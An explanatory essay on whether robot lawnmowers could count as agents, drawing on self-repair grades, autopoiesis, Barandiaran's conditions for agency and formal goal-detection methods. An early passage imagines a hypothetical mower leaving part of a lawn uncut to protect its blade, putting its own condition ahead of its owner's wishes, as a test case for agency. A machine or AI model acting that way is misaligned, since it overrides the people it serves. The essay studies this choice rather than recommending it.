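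*Mower E* could be mowing for its owner or to feed itself, depending on what it does when its fuel store is full. On the most favourable of the earlier figures, it needs only about a third of its clippings. If it keeps cutting once the store is full, it is cutting for the owner. If it stops and leaves the lawn ragged, cutting is a means of feeding itself, as it is for the sheep. Changing one line of code could turn either version into the other, so even the version that mows to feed itself doesn't hold its goal as firmly as a sheep does. But E still differs from C on the reassignment test, because the owner can't take away its blade and give it another job without also cutting off its fuel.

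*Mower F* needs to be tested with a harder conflict, such as a lawn where one part is full of stones that would damage its blade and motors, and there is plenty of fuel elsewhere. If F cuts the stony part and repairs itself afterwards, it maintains itself in order to mow. If it leaves that part long to avoid the stones, it puts its own condition ahead of its owner's wishes, and gives Steels and Haselager their strongest case among the six mowers. Smithers and Riegler would still object that F follows a ranking of goals that its designer wrote and F can't revise. Di Paolo and Iizuka would ask whether F's repairs keep its controller in existence, as eating does for the ewe's brain, or only keep the blade sharp and the wheels turning.

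## Checking repair and self-production

Mower F is the only one of the six that maintains its own body. How much this matters depends on what its repairs involve, because fitting a supplied blade is much easier than producing a new part, as an animal does when it grows a tooth. To grade a machine's upkeep, we ask what it does about a worn or broken part and what someone else still has to supply.

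### Four grades of upkeep

| Grade | What the machine does | Example on a mower | What must still come from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerating faults | Carries on despite the broken part | Steers with one weak wheel motor | Every repair |
| Replacing modules | Swaps a failed unit for a ready-made one | Fits a new wheel motor | Spare units |
| Repairing parts | Restores the part it already has | Sharpens its blade | Grindstones, oil, and a new part once the old one has worn away |
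| Making parts | Builds a part from raw material | Forges a blade from scrap steel | Raw material, energy and the first set of tools |

Roboticists often use "self-repair" to mean the second grade. *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (2017) describes it as detecting the faulty module, ejecting it and replacing it with a spare. The survey calls self-reproduction the "ultimate form of self-repair", but the robots it describes build copies of themselves from an infinite supply of parts, so someone else still has to make the parts.

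At the fourth grade, the result again depends on where we draw the machine's boundary. *AutoFac* (2021) proposes a fully automated factory that would keep designing and building robots for the task at hand. The robots alone would not make their own parts, but the robots and factory together would, at least until one of the factory's machines broke.

An animal can meet a higher grade without meeting all the lower ones. A ewe can limp on three legs, heal a cut, and grow wool and bone from grass, but she can't fit a new leg. She also gets only one set of adult front teeth. On rough pasture these often start to break or fall out when she is five or six, and then she struggles to graze. Mower F has an advantage here because it has a box of replacement blades.

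Upkeep also includes replacing whatever the machine uses up. *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation* (2025) defines self-maintainability as a system's ability to keep itself working effectively despite wear, outside disturbances and the consumption of materials. By this standard, most automated laboratories have almost no self-maintainability and rely on human care. For mower F, supplies would include oil and filters, and something would have to remove the ash.

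### Which part fails first

Suppose mower C works 200 days a year, mowing for 1,200 hours and charging 800 times. The lifetimes in the table are assumptions and don't describe any particular model.

| Part | Assumed life | First failure | Number used in ten seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blade | 200 hours | After about 33 days | 60 |
| Battery | 1,600 charges | After two seasons | 5 |
| Wheel bearings | 3,600 hours | After three seasons | 4 sets |

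The blade would have to last twelve times as long as this to outlast the battery, so the order doesn't depend much on the exact figures. The owner of the 1995 solar mower that was still running in 2025 had replaced only its blades. This fits the order in the table but also suggests the other parts can last much longer than the table assumes.

Better navigation also reduces wear. A mower that drives in neat strips needs to run about two hours a day instead of six, so its bearings would last about nine seasons.

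Moving from the second grade to the third reduces deliveries from 60 blades in ten seasons to three, if F can sharpen each blade 19 times. The ewe built her teeth from milk and grass, but even at the fourth grade F couldn't make a blade from what it eats, because grass contains almost no iron.

### Designing robots to maintain themselves

*Concepts of Self-maintaining Robots and Their Design* (Shi and Veres, 2021) sets out a theory for robots that must last for years without servicing. One use is in nuclear waste stores, where a contaminated robot has to stay inside even when it needs repair.

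Shi and Veres call a robot, or a team of robots, self-maintaining at level k if it can identify and replace all its failed modules whenever no more than k of them fail at once. Mower F can replace its blade and its wheel motors, but it doesn't reach even level 1 because it has only one repair arm and can't replace that arm if it breaks. A second arm would solve this, and so would a second mower that could repair the first. Shi and Veres warn that a team with no working manipulator has probably lost its ability to maintain itself.

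They keep spares on "cold standby", which means that a spare stays switched off until the robot needs it and so doesn't wear out. The probability that one kind of module is still working at time t is

R(t) = e^(−λt) + p × Σ e^(−λt)(λt)ᵏ / k!, summed from k = 1 to n − 1

Here k is a number of failures, not the level. λ is the module's failure rate, n is the number of modules including the one in use, and p is the probability that the robot notices a failure and completes the swap. The first term is the chance of no failures. The sum is the chance of some failures, but few enough for the spares to cover.

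Suppose F's wheel motor lasts five seasons on average, and we want F to run for five seasons, so that λt = 1. With no spare, the chance that F always has a working motor is 37%. If F never fails at a swap, one spare raises this to 74% and two raise it to 92%. If p, the chance that a swap succeeds, is 0.9, two spares give 86%, and no number of spares can give more than 94%. Beyond a certain point, F gains more from swapping motors more reliably than from carrying more spares.

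A robot also needs all its essential modules at the same time. If F has ten kinds of module, each with a 92% chance of lasting, the chance that all ten last is about 43%.

The formula assumes that an old module is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. This may be reasonable for a motor that a stone could jam on any day, but not for a blade that goes blunt on a fairly predictable date.

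In Shi and Veres's example, a system of six robots still has a reliability above 0.9 after 120 months. But they chose the failure rates as inputs, and even the least reliable module lasts more than ten years on average. A mower with a battery that wears out in two seasons would do much worse. Shi and Veres also expect human supervisors to deliver spare modules regularly, which leaves the robots at the second grade.

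### Robots that grow by taking in parts

Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues built robots that can add parts to their bodies (*Robot Metabolism*, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Columbia Engineering quotes Wyder as saying that truly autonomous robots must "physically sustain themselves" as well as think for themselves.

They set two criteria for robot metabolism. The robot must grow by its own abilities, with physical help only from other robots made of the same components. It may receive only energy and material from outside, and the material must come as robots or robot parts.

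Their building block, the Truss Link, is a 280-gram bar that can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres. It contains two motors, batteries and a small computer with a wireless connection. A magnetic ball at each end turns freely, so links can join at many angles. A link detaches by contracting fully, which pulls the magnets inside the bar.

The main experiment started with six loose links on a sloping track. Three formed a triangle and the other three formed a star, and the two shapes joined to make a flat diamond with a tail. This shape crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick.

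Wyder and colleagues report that the walking stick made the tetrahedron more than 66.5% faster on a 10-degree downward slope. The speeds in the table follow from their measurements.

| Shape | Links | Body lengths per step | Seconds per step | Speed (mm per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single link | 1 | 0.207 | 36 | 1.6 |
| Triangle | 3 | 0.057 | 36 | 0.4 |
| Tetrahedron | 6 | 0.267 | 36 | 1.8 |
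| Tetrahedron with walking stick | 7 | 0.198 | 16 | 3.0 |

With the stick, the robot covers less ground per step but takes more than twice as many steps. The triangle is slower than a single link, so growing did not make the robot faster at every stage. But the triangle can steer, while a single link only crawls back and forth.

The robots could also replace a part. Each link's program makes it contract and detach when its battery is nearly empty. In the trial, a tetrahedron attached itself to a fresh link, and then the operator triggered this routine in its old walking stick, which dropped off and rolled away down the slope. The robot toppled twice to get into position, picked up the new link and walked on. This took a little over six minutes. In other trials, robots crawled off a 30-centimetre ledge and broke apart on landing. Some put themselves back together, but several attempts failed.

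People still supplied a great deal:

- *Control.* An operator at a keyboard moved the links or started movements that the researchers had programmed.
- *Surroundings.* The researchers built the track with the slopes, the ledge and the obstacle that the robot needed. They adjusted it over 37 attempts at folding the tetrahedron, and the first success after the last adjustment came on the sixth try.
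- *Parts and energy.* People made the links, at more than $200 each in materials, put them within reach and charged their batteries.

To see how much the operator contributed, Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs with random commands. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3% of them, but the tetrahedron appeared in none. They infer that the tetrahedron would eventually appear in longer simulations. That is possible, but this result is evidence that the later stages need good control.

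The two criteria allow a human operator, because someone at a keyboard gives no physical support. A robot can therefore have a metabolism in this sense without working by itself. "Metabolism" is also a loose term for what these robots do, since they attach whole links and later drop them, whereas a sheep breaks grass down into small molecules and builds muscle from them. This is the second grade of upkeep, but these robots have the unusual advantage of being able to change their shape as well as restore it.

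In October 2026 four researchers at Columbia, including Hod Lipson, who also worked on robot metabolism, moved from growth to copying. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot of five identical modules that joined up with five loose ones. The new modules folded into a second robot of the same shape, which then broke away and could turn when told to. A three-module robot did the same. Each parent kept all its original modules, so the process resembles budding rather than a cell splitting in two. An operator again steered the robots, each design has succeeded once, and nobody has tested whether the offspring can copy themselves.

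### Systems that make themselves

Every robot so far starts with parts that somebody else made. In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things are different because they are self-producing, or "autopoietic". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components. These components continually regenerate the network and mark the system off from its surroundings.

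Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, illustrates this with a simplified protocell, a precursor of the first living cells. It runs on three reactions:

A → B + W
B → C + M
C + F → 2A

F (not mower F) is food that enters from outside, and W is waste. In one round, the cell turns one molecule of A and one of food into two molecules of A, one of waste and one of M. The M molecules join up into a membrane around the mixture. The reactions would stop if the membrane didn't keep the molecules from drifting apart, and only the reactions make new M to replace the membrane as it decays. The membrane must also let food in at the right rate, because too much would burst the cell and too little would starve it.

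Barandiaran builds up to such a cell from two simpler kinds of order. A rock is held together by the forces between its parts and needs no supply of energy. A tornado lasts only as long as energy flows through it, and its swirling helps to sustain it, but it can't adjust to keep itself going when the weather changes. A parked mower is like the rock, because its body will still be there next spring whether or not it has done anything.

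The American biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed a similar criterion based on energy. His autonomous agent must reproduce itself and complete at least one thermodynamic work cycle, in which a system uses energy to do work and returns to its starting state. This is different from a mower's cycle of working and refuelling. In a petrol engine, the cylinder stops hot gas from spreading in all directions, so the gas pushes the piston. The cylinder is a constraint, and someone had to do work to build it. As Barandiaran explains, Kauffman's agents use their work to build the constraints that direct their energy into further work.

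The engine of E, a grass-burning mower, completes hundreds of work cycles a minute, but none of that work builds a cylinder. If F can replace its cylinder, it uses some of its work to maintain its own constraints, but a factory has already done most of the work needed. Kauffman's requirement that agents reproduce seems too strong for whole animals, since a mule can't breed but is as much an agent as a horse. He could answer that the mule's cells still divide.

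### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) turn these ideas into a definition of an agent. They argue that three conditions are each necessary and together sufficient.

**Individuality.** The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings without relying on an observer. A pen, a lamp and a table form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues make a similar point about robots, whose parts are mechanically joined but count as a unit because a designer has a use for the whole. Where the boundary is drawn can change the verdict, as it did when we included the dock in mower C's energy budget.

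They argue that if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This shows that some systems must define themselves, but not that every agent must, because a self-defining observer could still draw the boundary of a lesser kind of agent.

**Being the source of the interaction.** An agent does things, instead of only having things happen to it. Barandiaran and colleagues call this interactional asymmetry. Checking whether the system supplies the energy can miss it, because a gliding bird steers itself with tiny wing movements while the wind supplies nearly all the energy. Measuring statistically whose changes come first may not distinguish a dive off a cliff from a fall, because the body moves in almost the same way for almost the whole drop.

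Their solution is to ask which side changes the terms of the interaction:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent and E the state of its environment. In the first two equations, each affects the other under a set of conditions Q. These equations are symmetrical, so they don't single out an agent. In the third, the system changes p, the part of those conditions within its reach, during some period T. The bird tilts its wings, and the same wind now carries it to the left. The diver pushes off with their legs, and gravity then determines the fall. The agent doesn't have to do this constantly, but it must do it repeatedly and systematically.

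This condition alone is easy to meet. A thermostat meets it by closing its contact, which changes how the boiler affects the room. Barandiaran and colleagues add that the change must come from the system as a whole rather than from a module inside it, but they admit that their account of such changes is incomplete.

An agent has norms of its own, meaning that it can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the agent itself. Unlike a planet, which can't fail to follow the law of gravity, a cell can fail to keep its membrane intact. This is bad for the cell whatever an observer thinks, because the cell then ceases to exist.

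Their own examples show how the conditions work together:

| Case | An individual? | Source of the interaction? | Norms of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No, the container holds it together | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water passively | Yes | No, physics alone drives it | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No, the tremors serve no norm | No |
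| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother is | Yes, it needs to stay warm | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each verdict applies to a particular interaction. The person with tremors is an agent when she reaches for a cup, and the kitten is one when it crawls to its mother.

Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, reports an objection to the kitten example from the cognitive scientist Fred Cummins. If we treat the cat family as one system, the source of the movement is inside it and all three conditions hold. Tomczyk takes this to show that the boundary depends partly on what the observer is studying, not that the original verdict is wrong. But the first condition was meant to provide a boundary that doesn't depend on the observer, so the objection is more damaging than Tomczyk allows. It puts the cat family in much the same position as mower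 C with its dock.

### Mower F against the conditions

The full definition makes individuality more precise. An agent contains a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that any of them would run down if cut off from the rest. The network also depends on conditions in its environment, and the agent changes its interaction with that environment in ways that help maintain some of these processes.

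F fits this wording surprisingly well. Cutting grass supplies fuel, the fuel runs the engine, and the engine charges the battery. The battery powers the wheels, the blade and the repair arm, and the arm replaces the blade, without which F couldn't cut. Every process depends on another and enables another. If F drives to longer grass when its fuel is low, it also changes its interaction with the lawn in a way that keeps the network running.

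F also has norms of a kind. With a blunt blade, it gathers less grass and eventually stops. The designer may have wanted sharp blades to keep the lawn neat, but this would happen whatever the designer wanted.

Three features of the theory count against F. In their table, Barandiaran and colleagues treat the cell as an individual because it *produces* its own organization, including its membrane. F replaces its blades and motors but produces nothing, and no process on board renews its frame or circuit board. They also say a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole, acts on the system like an outside constraint. F's fuel gauge and wear sensor work this way, using limits the designer set. Third, Barandiaran declines in a later paper to start from robots, because they need people for their design and "continued existence".

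The last reason is weaker for F than for any robot that exists. F depends on people only for its design and spares, and the ewe also depended on others, since it needed a mother and many generations of farmers. The first reason is the strongest. F meets most of the definition as written, but fails it as applied by those who proposed it. They require more than Haselager, who would accept a body and controller that together keep F's internal state stable.

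### Independence in behaviour and self-constitution

F and a bacterium are hard to compare on a single scale, because the bacterium can't map a lawn but makes its own body. *Autonomy* suggests treating constitutive autonomy (producing one's own identity) and behavioural autonomy as separate dimensions. Behavioural autonomy depends on how stably and flexibly a system deals with its surroundings.

| System | Behavioural autonomy | Constitutive autonomy |
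|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Keeps one reading steady | None |
| Mower with lidar and a map | Plans routes and resumes them after a disturbance | None |
| Mower C | Avoids obstacles and recharges | None, or very little |
| Mower F | Finds fuel and detects wear | None, or partial for replacing its parts |
| Bacterium | Swims towards food | Full |
| Sheep | Grazes, flees, learns and follows the flock | Full |

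Behavioural autonomy comes in degrees, though the review says nobody has settled how to measure them. One index it mentions is the time a system takes to return to a state after a disturbance. A tester could push a mapping mower off its line and time its return, but this would measure only stability. A machine that always returned to the same line would score well for stability but badly for flexibility.

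The two "none, or" entries in the last column reflect a disagreement. Varela held that a system is either autopoietic or not. The philosopher Mark Bickhard, whom the review also cites, counts a system as autonomous to the extent that it actively contributes to its own persistence. F scores nothing by Varela's standard, like a toy car, but more than C by Bickhard's, because C contributes to its own persistence only by going to the dock.

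### The objection that no robot passes

Every robot on sale fails the test of self-production, and so do all six mowers. *Autonomy* accepts this, quoting a 1974 paper by Varela, Maturana and Uribe on why such machines are "by constitution non-autonomous". Because they all fail, the test can't help someone choose between two robots or decide whether F is an advance on C.

One reply is that the distinction could still sort machines nobody has built yet. Varela thought that people could make autopoietic systems "at will", at least in principle, and chemists have tried to create models of cellular life in the laboratory since the early 1990s. This reply defends the theory but doesn't help anyone classify an existing machine such as a mower.

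Another reply is that what sustains itself needn't be a body. Barandiaran and colleagues allow the processes in the network to be patterns of brain activity, loops of sensing and movement, or social habits. A factory-made robot could then be an agent through its habits, but those habits would have to sustain themselves.

A small model shows what this could mean. Suppose a mower has a habit of circling a tree clockwise, and does so whenever the habit's strength, s, is above 1. Each day s falls by a fifth, then rises by 0.3 if the mower circles the tree. With daily practice s settles at 1.5, since 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.3 = 1.5. If a parked car blocks the way for one day, s falls to 1.2 and the habit recovers. If the car stays for two days, s falls to 0.96 and the mower stops circling the tree, so the habit dies out even though the mower itself works as well as before.

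The circling and the strength maintain each other, so this loop already has the form of the network in the definition. To be an agent, it would also have to protect itself, for example by making the mower find a way round the car. But an engineer could program that too, which brings back the earlier doubt about whether a line of code can install a survival drive. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that a single number is a module, not an organization of the whole. A network of habits, each depending on several others, would be a better candidate.

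Tomczyk instead argues that a system can meet the conditions without being alive as a whole. Her examples are a person closely coupled with a device, and certain groups of people. Both meet the conditions because of their living members, so they don't show that a robot could do so alone, and she leaves that question open. She also discusses the systems theorist John Mingers's objection that groups don't produce their own members, who come from elsewhere and can leave. If groups count as agents despite this, it is harder to exclude F for not making its own motors.

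The most useful reply for sorting mowers is to apply the first part of the definition to each activity and ask whether it belongs to the self-sustaining network. In C, driving and charging support each other, because C needs charge to drive and has to drive to its dock to charge. Cutting uses charge but enables neither of them, so it lies outside the network. The same is true of D. In E and F, cutting supplies the fuel, so it belongs to the network, as grazing does in the sheep. F's repairs to its blade also belong, because they maintain its ability to cut fuel. If C could change its own blade, that repair would lie outside the network, as its cutting does.

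A tester can check this without deciding whether any mower is an agent. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) describes the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's method of finding a part's function in a self-maintaining system by removing the part and watching what happens to the whole. C can do without its blade, as the reassignment test showed, but if we remove F's blade and hide the spares, F stops when its fuel runs out.

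## Testing observed behaviour with formal methods

A tester has to know how a mower works to take off its blade and hide the spares, but a neighbour watching it sees only where it goes. Several researchers have tried to work out how much we can learn from such movements alone, and most start from an idea of Daniel Dennett's.

### The intentional stance

Dennett described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. In the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as its designer intended, as we do when we set an alarm clock. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

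*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes a passage in which Dennett counts some computers as intentional systems, whether or not they can have thoughts or desires, because the intentional stance is the most efficient way to predict their behaviour.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws predict the parabola that a falling stone follows, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the shape of its path. For a thermostat, "heats when the room is too cold" and "wants the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple descriptions. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a neural network that can play well just by reacting to the position on the board. Describing the network's mechanism would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, so "it wants to win" is by far the simpler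 description.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests that the stance is worth taking only if it groups behaviour that a physical description can't. An animal looks for food in many ways, set off by different things it senses. A physiologist probably couldn't find anything that these movements share with each other but not with the rest of its behaviour, but we can group them by saying that the animal is looking for food. Mower C has only one way of getting home, so "it wants its dock" adds little to a description of the circuit. The phrase would add more if C could also follow the fence, navigate by its map or wait by the back door for its owner.

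### Devices and agents

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation:

1. List the devices that the system might be. A device is a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right".
2. List the agents it might be. Each agent has a goal and usually takes the best available step towards it.
3. Give every device and every agent a prior weight, which says how plausible it is before we watch.
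4. Calculate how probable the observed moves are under each description, and average these probabilities over each list, using the weights.
5. Apply Bayes' rule. If agents and devices start out equally likely as groups,

P(agent | moves) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device))

where M(agent) and M(device) are the two averages.

They tried this on a yellow triangle in a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices respond only to the kind of cell in front and the direction of the last move. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves in each, which gives 4²⁴ possible rules, or about 280 trillion. Their agents have only four possible goals, one for each balloon. Both kinds may make mistakes, and the calculation averages over different error rates.

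The experimenters chose the triangle's paths themselves. The scores in the table are negative natural logarithms of probability, so a lower score means a better explanation.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, by over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
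| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Along the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, by at least 30 million to 1 |
| Towards magenta, then to green | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, by about 700 trillion to 1 |
| Random, for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

(The wall-follower's scores imply longer odds than this, but the paper also gives a smaller gap between them, and the table uses that.)

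The clumsy route to the blue balloon is better evidence of a goal than the perfect route to the magenta balloon, because the blue balloon is so hard to reach by accident. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explains the wall-follower's path more simply than a desire to avoid walls, though Orseau and colleagues admit that the second explanation is tempting. Mower B would also be classed as a device. Both descriptions fit the random path badly, so the device description is only slightly better.

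The agent score for the path that changes direction depends on the extra assumption that an agent may occasionally switch goals. Without that assumption, the score is 92.14, and the path favours a device over an agent by about a trillion to one. Mower C stops mowing to go and recharge, so a tester who allowed it only one goal would probably conclude that it had no goals.

### Moving the dock

A smaller example shows the effect of each assumption. Suppose C can move one square at a time in four directions, and its dock is six squares to the east. We start with two hypotheses, each with a prior probability of one half. C is either a device that repeats a stored route of six squares east or an agent that takes the shortest way to the dock. Under both hypotheses, C makes the predicted move with probability 0.9 and each of the other three moves with probability 1/30.

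C drives six squares east. Both descriptions give this a probability of 0.9⁶ = 0.53, so the probability that C is an agent is still one half. Watching C repeat the same drive would not change that.

Now we put the dock six squares north of the starting point. If C's first move is north, that move is 0.9 ÷ (1/30) = 27 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. The probability that C is an agent rises to 27/28, or 96%, and a second move north raises it to 99.9%. If C instead drives east to where the dock used to be, the probability that it is a device rises to 96% after one move and 99.9% after two.

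The prior matters less as the evidence grows. A sceptic who started with a 0.1% probability for the agent hypothesis would raise it to 2.6% after one move north, 42% after two and 95% after three.

The choice of devices matters more. Suppose we add a device that drives towards the dock's beacon, and split the device half of the prior equally between it and the stored route. The beacon moves with the dock, so the beacon-follower goes north just as the agent does. The probability that C is an agent then rises to 66% after one move and can never exceed two thirds, however long we watch it cross an open lawn.

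To tell the beacon-follower from the agent, we could put up a fence with a gap to the west. The beacon-follower would keep pushing north against the fence, while the agent would drive west to the gap. Seeing one move west would bring the probability that the machine is an agent to about 98%. But a critic could then propose a device that follows fences, and we would need another trial.

The list of goals can also mislead us. If it includes "the place where the dock used to be", a mower that drives east again may be an agent with an odd goal.

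### A goal for every machine

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that such a goal can be constructed for any behaviour without randomness. They pair it with a set of beliefs that make the behaviour the only best choice: the machine "believes" that any other action would make success impossible. Mower A would then be an agent with the firm belief that one wrong turn means failure. They call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", and cite Orseau and colleagues' method as one that it challenges.

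The method can still work if it gives complicated goals a low weight. A goal that specified every one of A's turns would be about as long as A's program, so we would gain nothing by calling A an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting each device by 2⁻ˡ, where l is the length in bits of its shortest description, so that each extra bit halves the weight. They suggest similar weights for goals. But the list of devices then includes programs that plan, so a device can imitate any agent with a fixed number of extra bits. McGregor and colleagues doubt that their trivial goals would often be useful for explaining a real agent, and admit that their framework can't yet identify the better explanations.

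Another approach is to measure how strongly behaviour points to a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare how well a goal predicts a system's choices with how well a random guess does. Their example is a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time, and the same sums work for a mower at a fork in the path. If C turns towards its dock eight times out of ten, the best prediction based on that goal has an average log probability of

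0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess between two turnings scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so C's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mower that always turned towards its dock would have a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two turnings. So would one that always turned away from its dock, because that is just as unlikely to be an accident.

MacDermott and colleagues also found that easy goals give weaker evidence. In a simulated world with a cliff and an upward wind, the best possible behaviour scored 37.8 when the target was one square and 16.8 when it was three squares long. They rule out trivial goals, such as "make exactly these turns", by leaving the system's own actions out of the goal. A system also scores zero for any goal it can't affect, so Mower B on a carpet can't have short grass as its goal.

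### Would it have acted differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does, and so might mistake a rock for an agent if it happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The paper proposes a causal test, under which an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. The rock fails this test because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

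Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, the probability is 0.30. Suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times out of four. Left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that had learned this from repeated trials would switch. Kenton and colleagues count the mouse as an agent because it would switch.

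We can also use formal methods to tell a goal from a means. If we break the connection between the mouse's position and the cheese, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice. Its position was therefore only a means of getting the cheese.

Suppose a mower's lawn has two docks, and a fault makes the nearer one drain batteries instead of charging them. Mower C always uses the nearer dock, so it fails the test: it runs flat there, and does so again after its owner recharges it. A mower that learned from its visits would start using the other dock and pass. If its owner then switched off the learning and a new fault affected the other dock, it would fail.

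C's designer would have written a different program if the nearer dock had always drained batteries. Kenton and colleagues count this kind of adaptation towards agency. They say a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the heater cooled the room, but a thermostat together with the process that created it is one. They think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

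Including the designer makes the test much too easy to pass to be useful for sorting machines, though it is a reasonable way to explain why a thermostat seems purposeful. Mower A's designer would also have chosen different runs for a different lawn, and a spade's maker would have changed the blade for different soil. A tester who includes the designer should therefore say whether the adapting happens before the mower leaves the factory or on the lawn while it works.

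With the designer included, we can also check what C's charging is for. If nobody could use a charged mower for anything, the designer would have had no reason to make C recharge. So charging is a means to the goal of cutting, which agrees with the conflict test.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) doesn't consider how a machine was created. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard model of choosing actions without seeing everything that matters. The paper's test is whether we can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about what it can't see. A drawback is that even a machine with no outputs can have such an interpretation.

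The causal test is also harder to apply than it looks. When we moved the dock in the earlier example, C turned north only because its beacon signal had changed; its rule stayed the same. MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and colleagues never say what makes something part of the rules of the situation rather than an ordinary input. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies an agent if we treat the dock's position as part of the rules, but not if we treat it as an input, even though the mower and the lawn are the same in both cases.

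A graded version avoids some of this difficulty. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) rate a system on how it generates actions, how it represents their outcomes and how it adapts. A thermostat only reacts, without representing outcomes or adapting. A self-driving car models the effects of steering and adapts to conditions, and some robotic grippers also update their own rules after a failed grasp. On this scale, a mower with a map would be close to the car, and the mower that learned to avoid the faulty dock would be close to the gripper.

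### Picking out the thing to test

All these methods require someone to specify which system is being tested. Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system". *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), which studies simulated creatures, notes that a deeper account of agency would have to determine which elements make up the agent.

A neighbour who watches two identical mowers drive behind a shed and come out again may mistake one for the other. If the neighbour then joins the first half of one mower's path to the second half of the other's, the test may give a definite result for a path that neither mower took.

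Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, looks for entities before asking whether any of them is an agent. He works with simple mathematical universes that follow the same laws everywhere. Many existing methods pick out objects at one moment and then match them with objects at the next, which fails when similar objects collide. Biehl's objects are patterns that extend through time as well as space, so he doesn't have to match them up.

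His idea is that every part of an entity makes all the other parts more probable. For a pattern x and one way of dividing it into parts b, he calculates

log [ p(x) / Π p(b) ]

This measure compares the probability of the whole pattern with the product of the probabilities of its parts. Its value is the lowest result over all possible ways of dividing the pattern.

Suppose a mower's body is on a certain square 1% of the time, and so are its wheels. If they moved independently, we would find both there 0.01% of the time, but we find them there together 1% of the time. The ratio is 100, so its logarithm is positive. Now add a snail that is on the same square 1% of the time, regardless of where the mower is. Dividing the pattern into mower and snail gives a ratio of 1 and a logarithm of 0, so the mower and snail together don't make an entity.

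It is less clear whether the measure would group C with its dock. It might, because a dock on a lawn makes a nearby mower more likely. This is hard to check because the calculation is infeasible for large systems without major approximations, and Biehl's own worked examples have only two variables. He also notes that soap bubbles aren't agents, even though their parts make each other more probable, as the parts of living things do. His thesis defines action and perception for entities, but not goals.

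### Three classes of information processing

The best player at a poker table may still lose because of bad cards. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, use this example to argue that we can't judge a system's capacities from its behaviour alone. They look instead at how the system transforms its input I into its output R:

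- *Class I* systems have no memory. R = αI + noise, where α may change with time but doesn't depend on the input.
- *Class II* systems have memory but follow a fixed rule T, so that R = T[I] + noise.
- *Class III* systems change their own rule. After each output, Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ), where G determines how the rule changes.

Only Class III systems can be agents, according to Kagan and colleagues, though being in Class III isn't enough to make something an agent.

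A tester can tell the classes apart by applying an input that repeatedly rises and falls and plotting the output against it. In simulations, a thermostat's switch produced two fixed lines, one for "on" and one for "off", because each setting multiplied the input by a constant. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, repeatedly traced the same loop. A modified memristor that adjusted its own sensitivity traced a loop that slowly drifted.

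C is in Class II because it follows fixed rules and keeps track of its charge. Even B probably belongs there, because it has to remember a bump while it backs away. F is also in Class II if it repairs itself by fixed rules. A learning mower and Ashby's homeostat would both be in Class III.

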